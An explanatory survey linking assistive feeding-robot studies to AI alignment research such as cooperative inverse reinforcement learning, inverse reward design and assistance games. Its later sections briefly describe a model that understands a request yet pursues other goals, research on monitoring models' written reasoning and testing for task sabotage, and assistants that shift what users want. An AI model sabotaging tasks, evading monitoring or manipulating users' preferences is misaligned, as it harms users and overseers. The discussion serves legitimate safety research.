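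### What disabled users preferred

The participants in the 2017 feeding study could all feed themselves. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm feed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments in a lab. In the least autonomous version, users chose the food, the fork's angles for picking it up and for bringing it to the mouth, and when to start. Other versions each automated one of the last three decisions. For example, the robot could wait to start until its camera detected an open mouth.

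Users showed no clear preference for the more automated versions, even though these required less work from them. Answers from eight more people, who judged the robot from videos online, hinted that people may prefer the least autonomy when errors are frequent, but the differences were not statistically significant. With samples this small, the study could easily have missed a real preference in either direction. Still, it undercuts the assumption that people who find it physically difficult to control a robot will want to hand over as much control as possible.

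Participants with milder limitations expected more from the robot. Participants liked giving spoken commands when they ate alone, but their ratings of the web interface rose when they ate in company, where a spoken command would interrupt the conversation.

### Meals outside the lab

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, with Srinivasa as a senior author, reports two studies in everyday settings. Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, two co-authors with quadriplegia, helped design the system. Schrenk said he could learn to adapt to a robot, "but it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge". He died in 2023, months before a planned trial in his home, and his friend Ko continued the work.

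The user taps a piece of food in a live picture on a phone or tablet, then chooses from three possible outlines of it, so this system does not guess the goal from a joystick. The 2017 paper had argued against making people state their goals, on the grounds that it gets in the way of smooth collaboration. With a plate of food, though, a tap directly shows the robot which piece the user wants. The app also runs the whole sequence, so the user can pause the robot, send it back or redirect it at any time.

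In the first study, five participants and Ko each ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Across all the food, the robot succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts to pick it up, or 75%, with rates for individual users ranging from 65% to 88%. The University of Washington reports a rate of around 80% for entrées, the level that users in an earlier study considered good enough. Once food was on the fork, the robot brought it to where the user could eat it 94% of the time for one person and every time for the rest.

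Every meal had problems. Users solved 47 of them through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move the plate or restart the software. These totals make the system look a little better than it was, because one man, who was frequently bothered by pop-ups covering his screen, solved 22 of the 47. The other five users solved 25 problems, and researchers intervened 21 times during their meals.

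The robot was also slow. The typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The longest time came from an earlier, slower version of the software. Users still rated the robot above their caregivers for independence and for getting the bite they wanted when they wanted it. Usability grades ranged from F to A+. The man who gave the F could already feed himself some of the time, and thought the robot would help people who couldn't more than it helped him.

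### Five days at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself all ten meals. Without his help, the robot picked up at least 80% of bites in only five of those meals and brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth in six. He used the controls to complete the other bites.

Some of this was adjustment, such as checking the arm's preset positions before each meal against the height of the bed, the tilt of Ko's wheelchair and the position of his laptop. When reflections from his forehead confused the face detector, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head. At other times the detection was so poor that he didn't want the fork coming near his eyes automatically, so he steered it himself. It took him many separate movements to find a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, and after that he needed only one button.

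He also took over partway through a bite, letting the robot move above the food, then pausing it and doing the rest manually. He said that if the robot had kept failing and he hadn't had that option, he would have wanted to tell it, "Just give me regular control." But he did not want to control everything. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that".

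Ko called the experience "weirdly empowering", even though eating took him longer. He managed to eat in front of the television, and with a caregiver at the table. Another time a caregiver did the laundry while he ate, much as Srinivasa had hoped in 2019. Ko could not eat while working, because the robot needed too much of his attention. His caregivers worried about how few foods it could handle, and he thought they would reasonably prefer to feed him themselves if setup took too long.

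Researchers set up the robot and monitored its software at every meal, and the only user had helped design the robot. The study therefore shows that one motivated person could stay in charge of an unreliable robot, but not that a household could run one without researchers' help.

The lab has since started work on spoons, which would let the robot feed people soup, cereal and yogurt. *Articutool* (Martinez, 2025), a thesis that Srinivasa supervised, proposes a separate motorised wrist for the utensil to reduce spills. For *Study in Spoons*, a paper for a March 2026 workshop, Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues interviewed a man with quadriplegia who had used the fork version. They showed him videos of researchers eating with the new wrist and a spoon. He found a spoon less frightening than a fork, but when he saw the arm swing overhead on its way to the mouth, he said he "would have kill-switched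 immediately". He also rejected the researchers' idea of wiping the spoon on the bowl to prevent drips, because it would slow down every bite. The researchers dropped the idea and made predictable arm movements one of their main next goals.

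## How do these ideas connect to AI alignment?

A feeding robot that brings someone the wrong bite has misjudged what she wants. AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, deals with the same failure in far more capable systems. The main link between that field and Srinivasa's lab is Anca Dragan, who has worked in both.

### From robot arms to Gemini

After finishing her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2015, Dragan joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley. She ran a human-robot interaction lab there, became one of the lead researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and advised the self-driving company Waymo on how its cars predict and plan. Brown's *AI agents that do what we want* describes a talk Dragan gave in October 2023 on how lessons from robotics apply to large language models.

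Anca Dragan writes in her Underline biography that she is on leave from Berkeley to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. The research organisation FAR.AI still listed her as director at DeepMind in its profile of her in July 2026. Her post since then is unconfirmed.

In the abstract for her July 2025 invited talk, *What to optimize for*, Dragan traced a single interest from her PhD to Gemini. Even in graduate school, she suspected that deciding what a system should optimise was "deeper and harder" than working out how to optimise it. She was Srinivasa's student at the time, but she doesn't credit him or anyone else with the idea in the abstract.

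In an undated seminar abstract for the CMU Robotics Institute, Dragan argued that every robotics task is a human-robot interaction task because "its specification lies with a human". This argument applies even when nobody is near the robot, whereas Srinivasa's case for studying people starts when a robot enters their space. A robot vacuuming an empty flat won't bump into anyone, but somebody still had to decide how clean the floor should be and whether the robot should pick up the cat's toys.

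### Two players, one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) treats the problem of specifying a robot's objective as a game. It starts from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person is pursuing from her behaviour, and identifies two faults with using that method for alignment. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward as its own would learn from her morning routine to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that she acts as efficiently as possible, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

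In their game, θ stands for what the human wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value it might have. At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward R, which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and θ. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ),

where t counts the steps and γ, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Since the two share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and nobody has to program either behaviour.

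Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples.

| | She makes two staples | She makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
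| Value of her items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| The robot's response | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.90 | 50.00 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51.00 |

Working alone, she would make two staples. If the robot is watching, making two staples would suggest a strong preference for staples, so she does better to make one of each, even though this gives up 0.02. In general, starting with two staples yields 92(1 − θ) and starting with one of each yields 51, so one of each is better once θ passes 41/92. The same calculation for paperclips puts the upper limit at 51/92. When θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, her best demonstration therefore differs from what she would do alone.

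This reverses the roles in legible motion, with the person accepting a slightly worse action so that the robot can infer what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 paper on legible motion and call their approximate method analogous to the one in that paper. They tested their method on 500 randomly chosen rewards in a simulated navigation task. Robots that saw teaching demonstrations inferred the reward better than robots that saw efficient ones. But both players were simulated, so the result doesn't show that people teach this way.

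### Shared autonomy in the same terms

If θ does nothing except pick one goal from a list, the game becomes very close to shared autonomy.

| | Hindsight optimization | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the robot | The user's goal | The human's reward, θ |
| Evidence | Joystick commands | Anything the human does, including deliberate teaching |
| The robot's belief | A probability for each goal | A probability for each value of θ |
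| The robot's aim | Lowest expected remaining cost | Highest expected total reward |
| The human's part | Supplies evidence | Plans around what the robot will learn |

A cost is a negative reward, so the two aims match. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Dragan co-wrote, lists a 2013 paper by Dragan and Srinivasa and the 2015 hindsight optimization paper as small "assistance games", a newer name for this framework.

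The match is looser on asking questions. A robot that solves the full game will ask whenever the answer is worth the interruption, whereas one using hindsight optimization won't. But the full game is much harder to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a single-agent problem with one hidden state for every combination of world state and θ, which can still be enormous. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which Dragan also co-authored, cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

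The best pair of strategies also requires the human and robot to coordinate perfectly in advance, which the 2016 paper acknowledges is infeasible with real people.

### When the engineer writes the wrong reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, also with Dragan, applied the same reasoning to rewards that an engineer writes down. In their example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so when the robot later meets lava, nothing in her reward tells it to go round. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in her training environment scores well on what she truly wants:

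P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training),

where β measures how good a designer she is. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so the robot can't rule out either. It then plans for the worst reward that is still plausible and avoids the lava. This worked in simulated grid worlds, but the same caution would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

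### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

The robot studies gave the machine a short list of possible goals, such as three bites of food. Laidlaw and colleagues say earlier assistance games had at most about ten possible rewards, and they built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what she builds.

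A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. Their assistant uses a network to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches ahead for useful moves. With a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert human helper.

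This shows that goal inference can work with far more than ten possibilities. But the assistant's designers still told it that every goal is a grid of blocks, each of which is right or wrong. Somebody who asks an AI system for career advice has no hidden blueprint to check the answer against. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language-model training could use written task descriptions as the hidden goals and a second model as the judge, but they haven't tested this.

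### What if people aren't rational?

In *An Optimization-Based Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan calls people "approximately rational" in pursuing their intentions, and treats this as an assumption to improve on. The assumption can fail badly. In the Minecraft study, simulated builders that planned almost perfectly finished 96% or 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of people finished 44%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used that model to train their final assistant.

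Dragan gave another answer in an undated interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Anca Dragan*. She suggested that people who look irrational may be acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. For example, someone steering a simulated lunar lander may have too simple an idea of its physics. If the computer can learn how that person thinks the lander moves, it can work out where they expect it to go and send it there.

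Assuming that a user's errors come from a mistaken idea of how the robot's arm moves is more generous to her than treating them as noise, but the robot must then infer both her goal and her understanding of the arm from the same movements. If she pushes the joystick to the left of the mug, she could want the plate, or she could want the mug and have misjudged how the arm moves. If she wants the plate and the robot assumes she misjudged, it will "correct" an action that was right.

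Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report a proof from Google DeepMind that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world, and that observers can identify the beliefs in that model from the agents' behaviour without assuming strong rationality. The result may not apply to a beginner at the joystick, because it requires general competence.

### People whose wishes change

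In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person's reward parameter θ stays fixed throughout the game. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption and lets the AI system's actions change what the person wants.

Suppose someone rates an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of short videos at 4. An assistant keeps suggesting videos, and a month later she rates an evening of videos at 9. The assistant has improved her evenings from 6 to 9 by her new ratings, but worsened them from 6 to 4 by her old ones. But an assistant that always followed the old ratings could never help someone who hates piano practice in the first month and loves it by the sixth.

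The 2024 paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. Each one either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The paper also finds that existing training methods can reward questionable influence. The robot that pressures a user to switch bottles raises the same problem on a small scale.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the person's true reward rather than her approval. This is a good answer to concerns about flattery and concealment, but it doesn't settle which reward is the true one after the assistant has changed what the person wants.

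### Helping without guessing the goal

Dragan has also worked on assistants that don't infer a goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment, meaning how much her actions can affect what happens next. The assistant should write the predictable parts of a program and stop when she has a real choice to make.

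To create the training examples, they took code that people had written and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the training example ends after the third piece.

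In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. The reported p-value of .015 matches a one-sided test on 14 choices out of 18. A two-sided test would give about .03, so the evidence is decent for a small study.

Jonathan Ko wanted the feeding robot to divide the work in a similar way. But the coding assistant still relies on what programmers usually write. When most people would make the same obvious choice, it may not detect a decision to leave to the user, and anyone who wants something unusual will have to reject its suggestion.

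### When understanding the goal isn't enough

All these methods assume that the system will try to help once it knows what the person wants. In the 2016 game this is true by definition, because the robot receives the human's reward. Training a language model doesn't guarantee this, and a model could understand a request perfectly and still pursue something else.

Much of the work that Shah and Farquhar describe addresses this danger. Their team at Google DeepMind monitors the reasoning that models write out before answering, and sets up realistic situations to test whether a model will sabotage its task. Shared autonomy has no counterpart to this work, because nobody suspected the robot arm of having goals of its own.

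Dragan's stated concern has extended beyond hostile AI. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute's page *Anca Dragan*, she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon, though she thought side effects from capable, narrow systems could be catastrophic. The page lists only her Berkeley post, so the statement probably predates her move to DeepMind, and her view of the timing may have changed.

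### Assistive value alignment

Srinivasa's lab is also connected to alignment research through Henny Admoni, a former member who co-wrote the 2017 feeding study and later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Admoni and Kris Kitani supervised Newman's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*. Newman points out that two parties can have aligned values without settling whose preference takes priority, so he defines assistive value alignment more narrowly, as requiring the robot to identify the person's preference and carry it out.

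His early experiments look much like the lab's feeding studies. A person with a joystick steers a robot towards one of three goals while the robot updates its estimate of which one she wants. Newman and his colleagues also recorded eye gaze, body position and muscle signals. A model trained on the whole group to recognise what people were doing was much more accurate for some people than for others, which suggests a robot has to keep adapting to its user.

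He then moved to chores with no fixed list of goals, such as setting a table, and used large pretrained models to predict how each person would arrange it. In a simulated dishwasher task, the robot learned from the user's corrections when it put an object in the wrong place. After the simulated user's preference changed, Newman's method was immediately more accurate than the alternatives. That helps with changing wishes, but the experimenters changed the preference themselves, so the study doesn't address a robot that changes what its user wants.

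### Influence or common ancestry?

Newman models household chores as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so his thesis clearly draws on the Berkeley work as well as on Admoni's supervision. Srinivasa wasn't on his committee. The early experiments closely resemble the feeding studies, so the lab probably had some influence, though a joystick and three goals are a common set-up.

The record is stronger for Dragan, whom Srinivasa supervised and whose Berkeley papers cite their joint work. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) also cites hindsight optimization as an earlier method that treated human behaviour as evidence of intent, though the behaviour in that case was joystick commands rather than writing a reward function. These citations show that the Berkeley group knew the robotics work and saw the resemblance, but they don't show that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning grew out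 of it.

Much of the resemblance comes from older work. Russell had written about inverse reinforcement learning by 1998 and Abbeel by 2004, before they worked with Dragan on the 2016 paper. That paper also credits Alan Fern and colleagues with an earlier model of helping someone whose goal is hidden.

The exponential rule, under which behaviour is less likely the worse it scores, also has a shared history. "Inverse Reward Design" takes it from a 2008 paper by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, including Drew Bagnell, who later co-wrote the hindsight optimization papers with Srinivasa. Dragan based her thesis on the same principle of maximum entropy. Similar equations in the two fields are therefore weak evidence that one field borrowed from the other.

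### Srinivasa on artificial general intelligence

Srinivasa's only known remark close to this subject is in Thompson's feature on the feeding robot, from about 2020 or 2021. Thompson mentions that some people think home robots will need artificial general intelligence, AI that can adapt to new situations about as flexibly as a person. "If it exists, it would make my job easier," Srinivasa said. Thompson adds, without quoting him, that Srinivasa wants to solve problems people have today and doesn't want to wait.

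The remark is about how to build a useful robot. It doesn't show whether Srinivasa thinks advanced AI is dangerous, and the lack of a known statement about this isn't evidence of a view either way.
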